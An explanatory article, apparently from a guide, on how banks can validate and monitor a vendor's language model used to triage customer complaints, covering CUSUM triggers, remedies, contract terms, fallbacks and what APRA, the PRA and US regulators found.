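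A judge reached through an API can change without notice, just like the model it grades. If an update lowered its specificity from 98% to 97% while the true rate of faulty reasons stayed at 1.3%, the observed rate would rise from 3% to 4%. The old correction would then give an estimated true rate of about 2.6%, so the complaint system's rate of faulty reasons would appear to have doubled. Informa Connect therefore counts a change of judge as a trigger for re-validation. Li's check, in which the judge regularly regrades a fixed set of answers, would show that the judge had changed.

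Newer judge models are not always better. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement between successive MiniMax releases. Norman and colleagues measured a lower kappa on MT-Bench for GPT-5.4-mini than for GPT-4o-mini, which is almost two years older.

Replacing the complaint system's own model can also invalidate the correction. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so small errors become large ones when this number is close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for a Mistral judge on biology questions and found 0.38 when the judge graded one model's answers but 0.09 when it graded another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. A bank that switches models should have specialists grade a new sample before it relies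 on the judge again.

### From weekly counts to a trigger

A control chart plots a figure each week against a limit that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. With 300 random unflagged complaints, specialists would find an average of 0.64 misses a week. For rare events like these, the variance is about equal to the average, so the conventional limit of three standard deviations is

0.64 + 3 × √0.64 ≈ 3.0.

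The bank would raise an alarm if specialists found four or more misses in one week. This would happen by chance about once every 240 weeks. But if recall fell to 90%, the average would rise only to 1.6 misses a week, and the alarm would take about 13 weeks to sound. By then, the system would have missed about 390 more serious complaints than usual.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) is quicker because it carries evidence forward from one week to the next. Each week, the bank calculates

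new sum = max(0, old sum + misses found − 1).

The number subtracted lies between the normal average of 0.64 and the 1.6 expected after the fall in recall, so the sum tends to return to zero while the system is working normally and to climb after recall falls. Suppose the bank sets the trigger at five, and specialists find 1, 2, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 3 misses in seven successive weeks. The sum goes 0, 1, 1, 3, 2, 3, 5 and reaches the trigger, although no week had more than three misses.

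| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall in recall to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more misses in a random 300 | About 240 weeks | About 13 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches five | About 410 weeks | Eight or nine weeks |
| Eight or more misses in the 75 suspect complaints | About 180 weeks | About four weeks |

The cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms than the single-week rule and detects the decline sooner. The single-week rule is still useful for sudden failures. If recall collapsed to 60%, the rule would have an 87% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. The bank can run both if it accepts slightly more false alarms.

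The Federal Reserve and other agencies say that a model may need adjustment or redevelopment if outcomes analysis shows "persistent deviations" beyond a bank's performance thresholds. The business unit and the validator can agree to define "persistent" precisely, using a cumulative sum, before either knows the results. The bank's policy could require revalidation whenever the sum reaches five.

The last rule in the table is the fastest, but it takes four weeks only if the new misses resemble the old ones. If customers start reporting a new kind of fraud that neither the challenger nor the list of words picks out, the misses will fall among the other 9,000 complaints, and the count of suspect complaints will not change. The specialists would find these misses only through their random reading in that larger group.

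## What can validators do about a fault in a model they cannot retrain?

If a bank's own credit model develops a fault, its developers can retrain it. The nearest equivalent for a vendor's language model is fine-tuning, but OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers, and existing customers will not be able to start new training from 6 January 2027. Validators therefore have to get the fault corrected in the parts of the system the bank controls, limit the harm it does, or press for a different model.

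### Remedies in order of force

| Remedy | Faults it can cure | Faults it cannot cure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or retrieved documents | A missing definition or an outdated policy document | A type of complaint the model misjudges whatever its instructions |
| Add a filter or rule | A known pattern that simple software can recognise | Wording that nobody anticipated |
| Send uncertain cases to people | Marks that vary from run to run | Mistakes the model makes every time |
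| Narrow the permitted use | A weakness in one group of complaints that the bank can pick out beforehand | Errors spread across all complaints |
| Stay on a pinned version | A fault in a newer version | A fault in the pinned version or the software around it |
| Move to a fallback | An outage, a retirement or a serious decline | Errors that the fallback shares |
| Stop the system | Further harm from its marks | Harm already done |

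A new prompt costs almost nothing, but it can change how the system marks complaints unrelated to the fault. Suppose the invented bank adds the words "if in doubt, escalate". Each week, the system now misses 10 serious complaints instead of 20, but raises 900 false alarms instead of 120. Specialists need about 40 more hours a week to read the extra ones, and may start to skim.

The bank can add rules to its own software that work whatever the vendor does to the model. For example, the software could escalate every complaint that mentions a power of attorney, and treat any answer other than exactly "routine" as "escalate". The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) calls corrections to a model's output "post-model adjustments", and expects firms to report results with and without them. If the power-of-attorney rule caught four of the 20 misses, recall would be 96.8% with the rule and 96% without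 it. A bank that tracked only recall with the rules could keep adding them without noticing that the model was getting worse.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects firms to ask whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness point to a flawed design and, if so, to consider rebuilding the model. A bank cannot rebuild a vendor's model, but having to keep adding rules is a good reason to look for another model.

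To send uncertain cases to people, the bank must first identify them, which it can do by running the system on each case more than once. Suppose that each week the system always misses 12 serious complaints and marks each of another 16 borderline ones "escalate" only half the time. A single run would miss about 20. If the bank ran every complaint three times and escalated it whenever any run marked it "escalate", it would miss only about two of the 16, and the total would fall to about 14.

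Narrowing the system's use works best when the fault is concentrated in certain kinds of cases. If the system does badly on complaints in Polish, the bank can send those straight to staff. The bank can also keep the system's marks but use them differently, for example by no longer closing complaints marked "routine" with a standard letter.

Stopping the system does not recover serious complaints it has already marked "routine". If recall fell to 90% nine weeks before the bank noticed, about 270 serious complaints beyond the usual number would be among some 85,000 that no specialist had read. The bank would have to search these for the serious ones, perhaps starting with the complaints that a challenger would escalate.

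### Approval with conditions

Validators do not have to choose between accepting a system and rejecting it. They can recommend approval on terms that build in some of these remedies. For the complaint system, the conditions might be:

- complaints in Polish go to staff until validators have tested the system on them;
- specialists read 300 random unflagged complaints every week;
- the bank moves to its fallback within two working days if the cumulative sum of misses reaches five; and
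- approval lapses after six months, or when the vendor retires the version, whichever comes first.

The last condition is the most useful because it gives the business unit a reason to finish the work before approval lapses. If approval continued until somebody withdrew it, the unit could ignore an overdue condition without consequence. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly expects exceptions for a model's use to be temporary and to have senior management's support.

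The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. The bank should then inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance excludes generative AI, but a vendor's deadline for retiring a model is a good example of an urgent need.

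### Why a remedy needs its own test

The first line usually designs the remedy, because it runs the system. Its staff want the fault closed, and they have usually read the complaints that exposed it. If they rewrote the prompt using the 16 misses from the test set, the system would probably catch most of those 16 even if it did no better on other complaints. The validator should therefore test the new prompt on complaints that its writers have not seen.

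The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to compare a model's outputs before and after a material change with actual outcomes. The bank can start by running its fixed test set under the old and new prompts and reading every complaint whose mark changed. How much more it does should depend on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt does not justify 400 hours of labelling, but redefining "escalate" might.

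Validators who write the new prompt are no longer independent of it, so a colleague should test it. The bank also needs a record of which prompt was in use on which day. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt feature to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move prompts into their own code, where a bank can log each change.

### A forced migration

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the version the bank uses. The bank runs both the old and new versions on one week's 10,000 complaints. The two versions mark 300 of them differently, and specialists spend about 15 hours reading those 300 without seeing how either version marked them.

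| What the specialists find | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|
| Serious complaints | 12 | 9 |
| Routine complaints | 199 | 80 |

The new version misses 12 serious complaints that the old one caught and catches 9 that the old one missed, so misses rise from 20 to 23 and recall falls from 96% to 95.4%. False alarms rise from 120 to 239. The new version escalates 716 complaints instead of 600, which adds almost six hours of reading a week.

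The difference in misses is solid for that week, because the two versions gave the same mark to every other complaint. The level is another matter. If s is the number of serious complaints that both versions missed, then

old misses = s + 9, and new misses = s + 12.

The new version has three more misses whatever s is, but reading disagreements reveals nothing about s.

| Missed by both (s) | Total serious complaints | Old recall | New recall |
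|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 489 | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| 11 | 500 | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 14 | 503 | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| 40 | 529 | 90.7% | 90.2% |

The figure of 11 comes from the random reading of unflagged complaints, which gave an estimate of 20 misses a week for the old version. The new version meets the 95% standard only if s is 13 or less, so its margin is two complaints. After a year of random reading, the old version's recall was known only to be between 94.5% and 97.1%. The corresponding range for the new version is roughly 94% to 96.6%, which extends below the standard, so the random reading has to continue through the migration.

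One week is also a small sample for judging which version is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to nine would occur about two times in three. Some of the 300 disagreements would have appeared between two runs of the old version, and the bank can find out how many by running it twice.

Even so, the validator should reread the 12 new misses closely, which takes just over half an hour. If seven of them described a carer emptying a customer's account, the new version would be missing most of the roughly ten such complaints that arrive each week, and the bank could confirm this with its separate set of 100. The nine new catches are welcome, but they do not help the customers whose complaints the old version would have caught.

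If a clearer definition in the prompt fixes the problem, the bank can retest and migrate. If not, the bank can write a rule that sends these complaints to staff, or choose a different model. OpenAI advises migrating customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. The bank must also work out which output is right, which takes most of the time.

### Which rights must come by contract

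The bank can do all of this only if it hears about the retirement and can run both versions for long enough, which are matters for the contract. OpenAI's published standard services agreement (May 2025 version) and its retirement policy together give a good idea of what a customer gets without negotiating.

| Right | What validators need | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to retest before a change takes effect | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality, with no stated lead time |
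| Overlap | Old and new versions running together | The old model works until its shutdown date |
| Version retention | Use of the tested version after retirement | Dedicated capacity in some cases, through the sales team |
| Incident reports | The dates of a fault and the share of requests affected | No specific commitment on faults in answer quality |
| Test access | Permission to send repeated and hostile inputs | The customer must evaluate accuracy but may not reverse engineer the service |
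| Audit | Evidence of how the vendor tests and changes its models | An outside auditor's report on security, at most once a year |
| Exit | Time to gather evidence and leave without penalty | Five business days after notice of a harmful update to give 30 days' notice |

The five-day window is too short to gather most of the evidence a validator would want. The bank could rerun its 400 serious test complaints in an afternoon, but its cumulative sum would take eight or nine weeks to detect a fall in recall to 90%. OpenAI also has to recognise that the update reduced functionality before it sends the notice, and it cannot see an individual bank's recall. ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, and the version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers describe the same window.

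Leaving may also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately unless the customer ends the agreement for cause. A bank planning to commit to a minimum spend should ask, before it signs, whether a harmful update counts as cause.

OpenAI promises that its services will materially match their documentation, but not that answers will be accurate or that it will correct defects. With some exceptions, such as gross negligence, it limits its liability to what the bank paid it in the previous 12 months. If the bank used GPT-6 Astra only to sort complaints, the limit would be about $5,200 plus the charge for the answers, and one of the bank's customers could lose more than that to a single missed fraud.

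The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, which is a strong argument that testing is allowed. But OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks its policies, and a batch of hostile test complaints could look like an attack, so the bank would be safer getting written permission before testing.

Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines how well a company's controls worked over a period. Such a report can show, for example, that the vendor restricts access to customers' data, but it does not measure how well a model sorts complaints, which is what the validator needs to know.

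A large bank may get better terms, but there is little public evidence that it will. *APRA's AI letter* (Teys and Gordon, 2026), a law firm's article, says the firm's clients often complain that the major language model providers will not negotiate on notice of updates, incidents or audit. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that US regulators also found similar gaps in transparency among the companies that run banks' main account systems.

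Teys and Gordon advise clients to press for the terms anyway. Clients who don't get them should record what they could not see, how they assessed the risk and why they accepted it. This record helps a validator because it shows who accepted the risk. Teys and Gordon also warn that a contractual right is of little use unless someone exercises it. If the contract entitles the bank to a yearly audit report, somebody has to request it and read it.

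### Testing the fallback before it is needed

Australia's prudential regulator expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations (APRA, 2026). Teys and Gordon suggest testing the fallback by asking whether existing staff could return to a manual process within 48 hours, using written procedures.

The complaint system might well fail it. Reading all 10,000 weekly complaints takes 500 hours. If the bank has six specialists who each work 35 hours a week, they could read 4,200 complaints and would leave 5,800 unread, including about 290 serious ones. The system they replaced was missing only 20 serious complaints a week. The bank has a manual fallback on paper, but using it would leave customers far worse off.

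A weaker model can make the fallback workable. Suppose the simple classifier from the earlier comparison, with a recall of 85%, picks out 1,200 complaints, including 425 serious ones. Specialists could read those in 60 hours and spend the other 150 on a random 3,000 of the remainder, where they would find about 26 more serious complaints. About 49 would go unread each week, compared with 290 without the classifier. If the bank builds such a classifier, it should train it on specialists' labels. OpenAI's agreement generally bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so if the bank trained on that output, it would have to establish whether a complaint classifier counts as a competing model.

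A bank can only know that its fallback works by using it. It could run its test set through the fallback every quarter and then let the fallback handle one day's live complaints. This drill finds problems such as an expired password or a prompt that the second vendor's model handles differently. It also keeps the bank's access to the fallback model. Microsoft closes some older models to new customers before retiring them, so a bank that had named one as its fallback but never set it up might be unable to get access.

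A backup model from the same vendor may be enough if the vendor withdraws one model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It will not help if the customer's account stops working. OpenAI, for example, has the right to suspend a customer's access to all its services. A backup from a second vendor could also fail at the same time if both vendors depend on the same cloud company.

A shared dependence can greatly increase the time that the incumbent and the fallback are down together. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime came from a platform they share, both would be down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

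Even a fallback with a separate provider may struggle when a large vendor fails, because other firms will be turning to the same few alternatives. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that a workshop of financial and technology firms found limited alternatives for both models and computing power, drawing on a survey of members' own contacts. A manual process, or a small model on the bank's own machines, doesn't depend on those alternatives.

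### Who may block a launch or stop a live system

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, validators make recommendations, but a separate committee or individual makes the approval decision. That approver should make sure the bank acts on the recommendations, and validators should be able to take their concerns to the board. Validators therefore have no veto unless the bank's own policy grants one.

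Blocking a launch is easier than stopping a live system. A system cannot launch until the authority approves it, so a validator can delay the launch by declining to recommend approval. Once the system is live, it keeps running until somebody stops it. That person must interrupt a service on evidence that may turn out to be a false alarm. Colleagues will notice the interruption at once, while the complaints that the system missed may not come to light for months.

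The bank can correct some of this imbalance in advance. For example, its policy could let the head of validation move the system to the fallback for up to three working days when a trigger fires. The committee would then have to confirm the decision or reverse it, with written reasons. A workshop of the Bank of England's consortium proposed a similar, more general approach in which firms should identify the type of failure, detect its signs, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls defined beforehand.

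Commercial pressure often works through staffing. The complaint system needs about 45 hours of specialists' time a week, including the random reading, against 500 for a fully manual process, which saves the equivalent of 13 full-time staff. Once the bank has moved those people to other jobs, stopping the system would leave thousands of complaints unread, so any committee would hesitate to order it. The validator's formal power would not have changed since launch, but the bank would have too few staff to let the validator use it. The conditions of approval should therefore include a minimum number of trained staff.

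A lack of tested alternatives has the same effect, because the business unit can then argue that the choice is between a faulty system and none at all. A validator who has kept a challenger model running can point to it as another option.

### When caution does more harm

Validators can also be too cautious. Suppose that without the system, the bank's staff catch 90% of serious complaints and miss 50 a week. A system with a recall of 94.5% would fail the bank's standard, but it would miss only 27 or 28 a week. If validators refused approval for 12 weeks while the business unit improved the prompt, staff would miss about 270 more serious complaints than the faulty system would have.

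Supervisors and firms recognise the danger. APRA warns that firms that fail to embrace AI may be at a strategic disadvantage. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the consortium said firms often classify generative AI systems as high-risk under frameworks such as SS1/23, which can make it hard to keep controls proportionate. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the rating.

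The argument is good when the bank has measured how well its existing process works. Many business units will assert that staff do worse without measuring it, and a validator can reasonably ask them to have specialists re-read a sample of staff decisions. If the 90% figure holds up, approval with conditions is usually better than refusal, because customers get the improvement while the bank works on the fault.

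A fault that falls on one group of customers is unacceptable even if the new system performs better on average. If staff used to catch nine in ten complaints about carers and the new system catches three in ten, the bank can launch it for everything else and leave those complaints with staff, provided it can reliably pick them out.

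## What have supervisors found when they looked?

A firm's remedies for a faulty vendor model depend on measurements, contracts and fallbacks that it has to arrange in advance. Australia's prudential regulator looked at some of the country's largest financial firms in late 2025 and found that few had made these arrangements.

### Large firms in Australia

The regulator, APRA, studied a selected group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and reported its observations in a letter to the whole industry in April 2026. The letter doesn't give the names or number of firms, and it mentions no tests of their models. It covers AI in general, although several findings concern AI that firms buy.

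All the firms were adopting AI. Many were trialling or introducing it for tasks similar to complaint sorting, such as triaging insurance claims and processing loan applications.

APRA found that directors were keen on the benefits, but many boards were still acquiring the technical knowledge they needed to question the risks. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable model behaviour. This makes a validator's job harder, because a director who has seen only the vendor's slides has little reason to side with the validator when a business unit wants to launch a model.

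Firms also relied on sampling and on checks made at one point in time. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or a failed control. APRA considers the older methods ill-suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". This criticism still applies to a pinned version of a vendor's model, which does not learn from a bank's complaints, because the software around it and the complaints themselves can change. The invented bank still has to use samples to estimate missed complaints, because it could not afford the 470 hours a week that specialists would need to read every unflagged complaint, but it needs to repeat the sampling.

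Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, and their work often lagged behind deployment. APRA now expects both functions to be able to assess AI systems independently.

APRA also found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. It saw little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in data handling. APRA's letter does not say whether firms had asked for these terms and failed to get them, as Teys and Gordon's clients did, or had never asked.

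Some firms may not know which model they are using. If the invented bank bought complaint-handling software instead of calling an API itself, the software company might send the complaints to another company's language model and switch models without telling the bank. The validator could still measure recall, but could not pin a version or read the right system card. APRA found that such hidden dependencies limit a firm's ability to assess a model's performance, bias and security for itself.

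### The PRA's review of AI governance

In 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed how banks govern AI and machine learning models. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in two sessions for chief risk officers, on 20 and 22 October. These were not necessarily the firms it reviewed. The PRA's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), do not give the number of firms reviewed or explain how the PRA chose them, but they show that it compared firms' policies with the model inventories those firms had submitted.

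The slides never mention language models or vendors. Most of the findings carry over to a vendor's language model, but some need adapting.

| What the PRA found or advised | How it applies to a vendor's language model |
|---|---|
| Some models were in a lower tier than the firm's policy required | Applies directly |
| Policies set few numerical limits for monitoring | Applies directly |
| Checks every six months may be too rare | Applies, although the PRA was thinking of models that recalibrate themselves |
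| Attribution methods mislead when inputs are correlated | Mainly concerns models with a fixed list of inputs |
| Development data may not represent real customers | The bank cannot inspect the training data, but its own test set can have the same fault |
| Firms should consider fallbacks, challengers and kill switches | Applies directly |

A model's tier determines how thoroughly the bank validates it. In the PRA's example, a firm's policy was to rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory listed some as low. Correcting such a mismatch doesn't require looking inside the model. The PRA also warned that models that seem minor individually can add up to a larger risk when a firm uses the same technique in several countries or portfolios.

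Firms often said that monitoring frequency depended on a model's tier, but their policies broadly lacked numerical limits. The PRA thought the checks were too infrequent. If the invented bank checked its complaint system every six months, and recall fell from 96% to 90% the day after a check, the system would miss about 780 additional serious complaints before the next check.

Attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. According to the PRA, they assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose a credit model uses income and rent, which tend to rise together. A method that varies rent while holding income constant will test the model on people with very low incomes and high rent. The training data contained almost nobody like that, so the model's predictions for them are close to guesswork, and the method may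 rank the two inputs wrongly.

Validators could have a similar problem with text. Deleting words from a complaint one at a time shows which deletions change the mark, but no customer would write many of the resulting sentences. Rewording tests are safer because a specialist confirms that each new version still makes sense.

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some Claude models worse after customers had started using them, and testing before launch would not have revealed these faults. The PRA's slides attribute declining performance to poor testing during development, which therefore does not hold for a vendor API. The PRA's practical advice is more useful here, as it suggests that firms approve fallback models in advance, set measurable triggers for re-validation and, in extreme cases, have a kill switch, because a model may deteriorate too fast to repair.

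The PRA also recommends tracking small changes, which can add up to a large one. A bank can track changes to its own prompt, but it has no list of the small changes its vendor makes.

### How much firms know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms about AI four times. The latest results, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The firms described their own practices.

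According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. While 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built, only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%, was applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

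DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A written policy requiring 95% recall would do little for the invented bank's customers if nobody measured recall after launch.

A week before the survey, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on its supervisory work, contact with industry and schemes for testing AI. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Gaps in monitoring also appear in APRA's letter and the survey.

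### What firms told the Bank of England

Firms described a different problem at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025 for UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. The Bank published a summary in February 2026 without attributing any remarks. Several participants said that traditional validation would be unsustainable as generative AI spread, because it emphasises understanding a model's inner workings. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for whole systems.

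The participants are right that validators need other methods. But these methods protect customers only if firms use them, and a year later only about half of the firms in the survey reported ongoing monitoring. If a firm drops the old kind of validation before it has built the new kind, its models go unvalidated in the meantime.

Participants also said that caution in the second line may delay deployment, though they disagreed about whether there was too much of it. They suggested that the caution came from a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to be able to demonstrate full compliance. In Australia, APRA also blames a shortage of skills, but for checks that lagged behind launches rather than for the delays described in Britain. An overstretched team could easily cause both problems, holding up one system for months while another goes live without a proper review.

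In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts that advises the Bank and the FCA, raised the related concern that firms often rate generative AI as high-risk. If nearly every system is rated high-risk, the rating no longer helps validators decide where to spend their time. The complaint system deserves the rating because its errors can leave fraud victims without help, but a tool that tidies up the minutes of internal meetings probably does not. Participants in the workshop that discussed the problem suggested letting firms take mitigating factors into account.

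This seems to contradict the PRA's finding that some models were in too low a tier. The two may concern different models, since the PRA looked at machine learning generally. They may also be connected, because a business unit that expects a high rating to bring months of work has a reason to argue that its tool is simple or is not a model. When the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together senior heads of model risk from ten UK banks and building societies on 9 October 2025, they discussed incentives to classify or declassify models to manage the workload.

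Consortium members speak for themselves and not for their employers. The Bank of England records in the June minutes that the workshops' conclusions will appear in a final publication later in the year. Breeden and Woods (2026), two of the Bank's deputy governors, wrote to ministers in April that the PRA intended to build on its model risk principles in 2026, using what it had learned about good practice.

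### The United States and the euro area

In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that focused more on supervisors than on banks. Auditors reviewed agencies' documents and interviewed seven federal financial regulators, along with industry groups, consumer advocates, researchers and others. They interviewed only four deposit-taking institutions and three technology providers, and the GAO cautions that the interviews do not represent all companies.

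Regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. JD Supra's *GAO report focuses on AI use in financial services* notes that most of them considered their powers sufficient. That assessment is now out of date because, eleven months after the GAO report, the three main bank regulators replaced their model risk guidance with new guidance that excludes generative AI. GAO had compared the earlier guidance with a federal framework for managing AI risk.

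The GAO mainly criticized the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. The NCUA's model risk guidance lacked detail and, unlike the bank regulators, the agency had no authority to examine technology companies that serve the institutions it supervises. The GAO had suggested in 2015 that Congress consider granting that authority. The NCUA generally agreed to update its guidance, but CU Times (2025) reports that by July it had decided guidance for specific uses of AI would work better. The GAO lists its recommendation to update the guidance as open.

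The European Central Bank's best-known intervention of 2026 was about security. It gave lenders, including the European units of JPMorganChase and Citi, until 31 October to fix weaknesses in their defences against AI-related cyber threats (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). A lender could meet that deadline without measuring how well its language models work.

### Which gaps can one firm close?

Firms could fix some of these problems themselves with more money, skill or attention, but others depend on the vendor or on what happens at other firms.

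| Gap | What would close it | Can one firm do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the wrong tier | Comparing the inventory with the policy | Yes |
| No numerical limits or continuous monitoring | Labelled samples and agreed triggers | Yes |
| Boards that rely on vendors' presentations | Test results from the firm's own validators | Yes |
| Risk and audit staff without AI skills | Hiring, training and better tools | Yes, but not every firm at once |
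| No tested replacement for a provider | Drills with a second vendor or a manual process | Partly |
| Contracts without notice of model updates | Terms that the vendor accepts | Only with enough bargaining power |
| Unknown models inside purchased software | Disclosure by each supplier in the chain | No |
| Small errors shared by many firms | Comparison of results across firms | No |

Monitoring is the clearest example of a gap that a firm can close alone. Specialists at the invented bank spend 15 hours a week reading 300 unflagged complaints. A skills gap is harder to close because firms are competing for the same people. The Consortium's workshop on concentration identified the shortage of AI talent as a possible risk to the whole system.

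The invented bank would pay about $5,200 a year to send its complaints to GPT-6 Astra, plus the charge for the answers, and no large vendor will rewrite its contract terms for that amount. Participants in roundtables held by the Bank of England suggested that it could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI providers. They also said that negotiations were slow because familiarity with what regulated firms need was inconsistent. Common terms would help with both the small customer's lack of bargaining power and the slow negotiations.

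Firms could also detect more by pooling their results. Suppose that, after a vendor's update, a model misses 12 of one bank's 400 serious test complaints that it used to catch, and catches four that it used to miss. Under McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the bank could not be confident that recall had fallen. If ten banks with the same results combined them, the split would be 120 to 40, and the probability would be far below one in a million. The banks would need to share only the counts, not the complaints. Consortium members similarly warned that correlated errors could spread gradually and become apparent only through comparison between firms.

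Wraight reports that Britain's new regime for critical third parties covers only resilience, and that the Treasury has designated four companies under it: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although some banks use their models through companies that are. The regime would probably not help if a model stayed online while its recall fell.

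### How much weight can the findings bear?

APRA, the PRA and the FCA withheld firms' names, which probably made the firms more candid but prevents outsiders from checking the findings. "Few" and "many" are also imprecise. "Few" firms with continuous validation could mean 20% of them (two out of ten) or 5% (two out of 40).

The samples are not representative. APRA chose large firms, so its findings may not apply to a small bank, which may have fewer specialists or use so little AI that its staff know every system well. In the UK survey, the ten firms that reported the most AI systems accounted for 43% of the total, so figures such as the 39% of systems that came from third parties partly reflect what those ten firms do. The UK regulators also caution against close comparisons with earlier surveys, because the respondents and the scope have changed.

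More seriously, the supervisors describe policies, contracts, skills and monitoring, but they don't report recall or any comparable measure of how often the models err. A bank with every weakness in APRA's letter could still catch more serious complaints than a bank with excellent governance, say 98% against 85%, because it happened to choose a better model.

No one tested whether better validation reduces harm. It plausibly does, since a bank that measures recall every week should notice a fall sooner than one that checks twice a year. But validation also costs money and delays systems that may be better than the staff they replace. A supervisor could learn more by having specialists at several banks re-read a random sample of complaints that AI had marked routine, then comparing the miss rates of banks with and without continuous monitoring. This would not prove that monitoring lowers miss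 rates, because well-run banks may be more likely to monitor continuously and may also miss fewer complaints for other reasons.

Some of the findings are still fairly secure. APRA examined Australian firms from the outside, and the UK survey asked firms about themselves, yet both found that monitoring was patchy and that firms relied heavily on what vendors told them. Firms also have little reason to exaggerate either weakness to a regulator.

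### When should an examiner be able to object?

In its April letter, APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement action against firms that manage AI risks inadequately. Two of the main US bank regulators have taken the opposite approach.

When US examiners find a serious weakness at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal criticism that the bank is expected to address. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that limits the use of MRAs. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) allows an MRA for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to. It also allows one for a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund or an actual violation of a banking-related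 law. Examiners can mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank decides whether to act on them and need not present them to its board.

The rule took effect on 2 November. The law firm Cooley expects fewer criticisms and enforcement actions as a result (*FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Fed has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

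Suppose the complaint system's recall fell to 90%, and each of the 30 additional complaints it missed every week cost the bank $2,000 in compensation. That would be about $3.1 million a year, a small sum for a bank with $30 billion in assets. Customers would bear most of the harm, and an examiner who found that nobody was monitoring recall could probably offer only an observation. To go further, the examiner would have to show an actual violation of law, such as a consumer protection law, and by then customers may already have lost money.

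Under the rule, examiners can act before harm occurs if material financial damage is reasonably foreseeable. The threshold for materiality is lower for banks with greater risks. At a large, complex bank, examiners may also assess harm within a narrower part of the bank, such as one line of business.

Banks had long wanted a change. Winthrop, another law firm, describes complaints about inconsistent findings and about supervisory expectations with no clear link to financial risk or the law. The American Action Forum, a think tank, thinks the change could reduce overreach by examiners and lower the cost of compliance, but doubts that much will change unless supervisors' culture does. Banking Dive reports that the agencies want examiners and banks to concentrate on material financial risks instead of policies, process and documentation.

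Opponents argue that AI makes this a bad time to limit examiners. According to Law360, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat warned that the higher bar could obstruct the oversight regulators need to keep up with AI-enabled risks. State attorneys general are also pressing for more scrutiny. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with the federal agencies', which have spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

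The critics are right about the effect on validators. Missing monitoring, untested fallbacks and reliance on a vendor's assurances are process weaknesses, and they are cheapest to fix before they cause a loss. But in most such cases, a validator can now warn a business unit only that supervisors may make a comment, which the bank is free to ignore.

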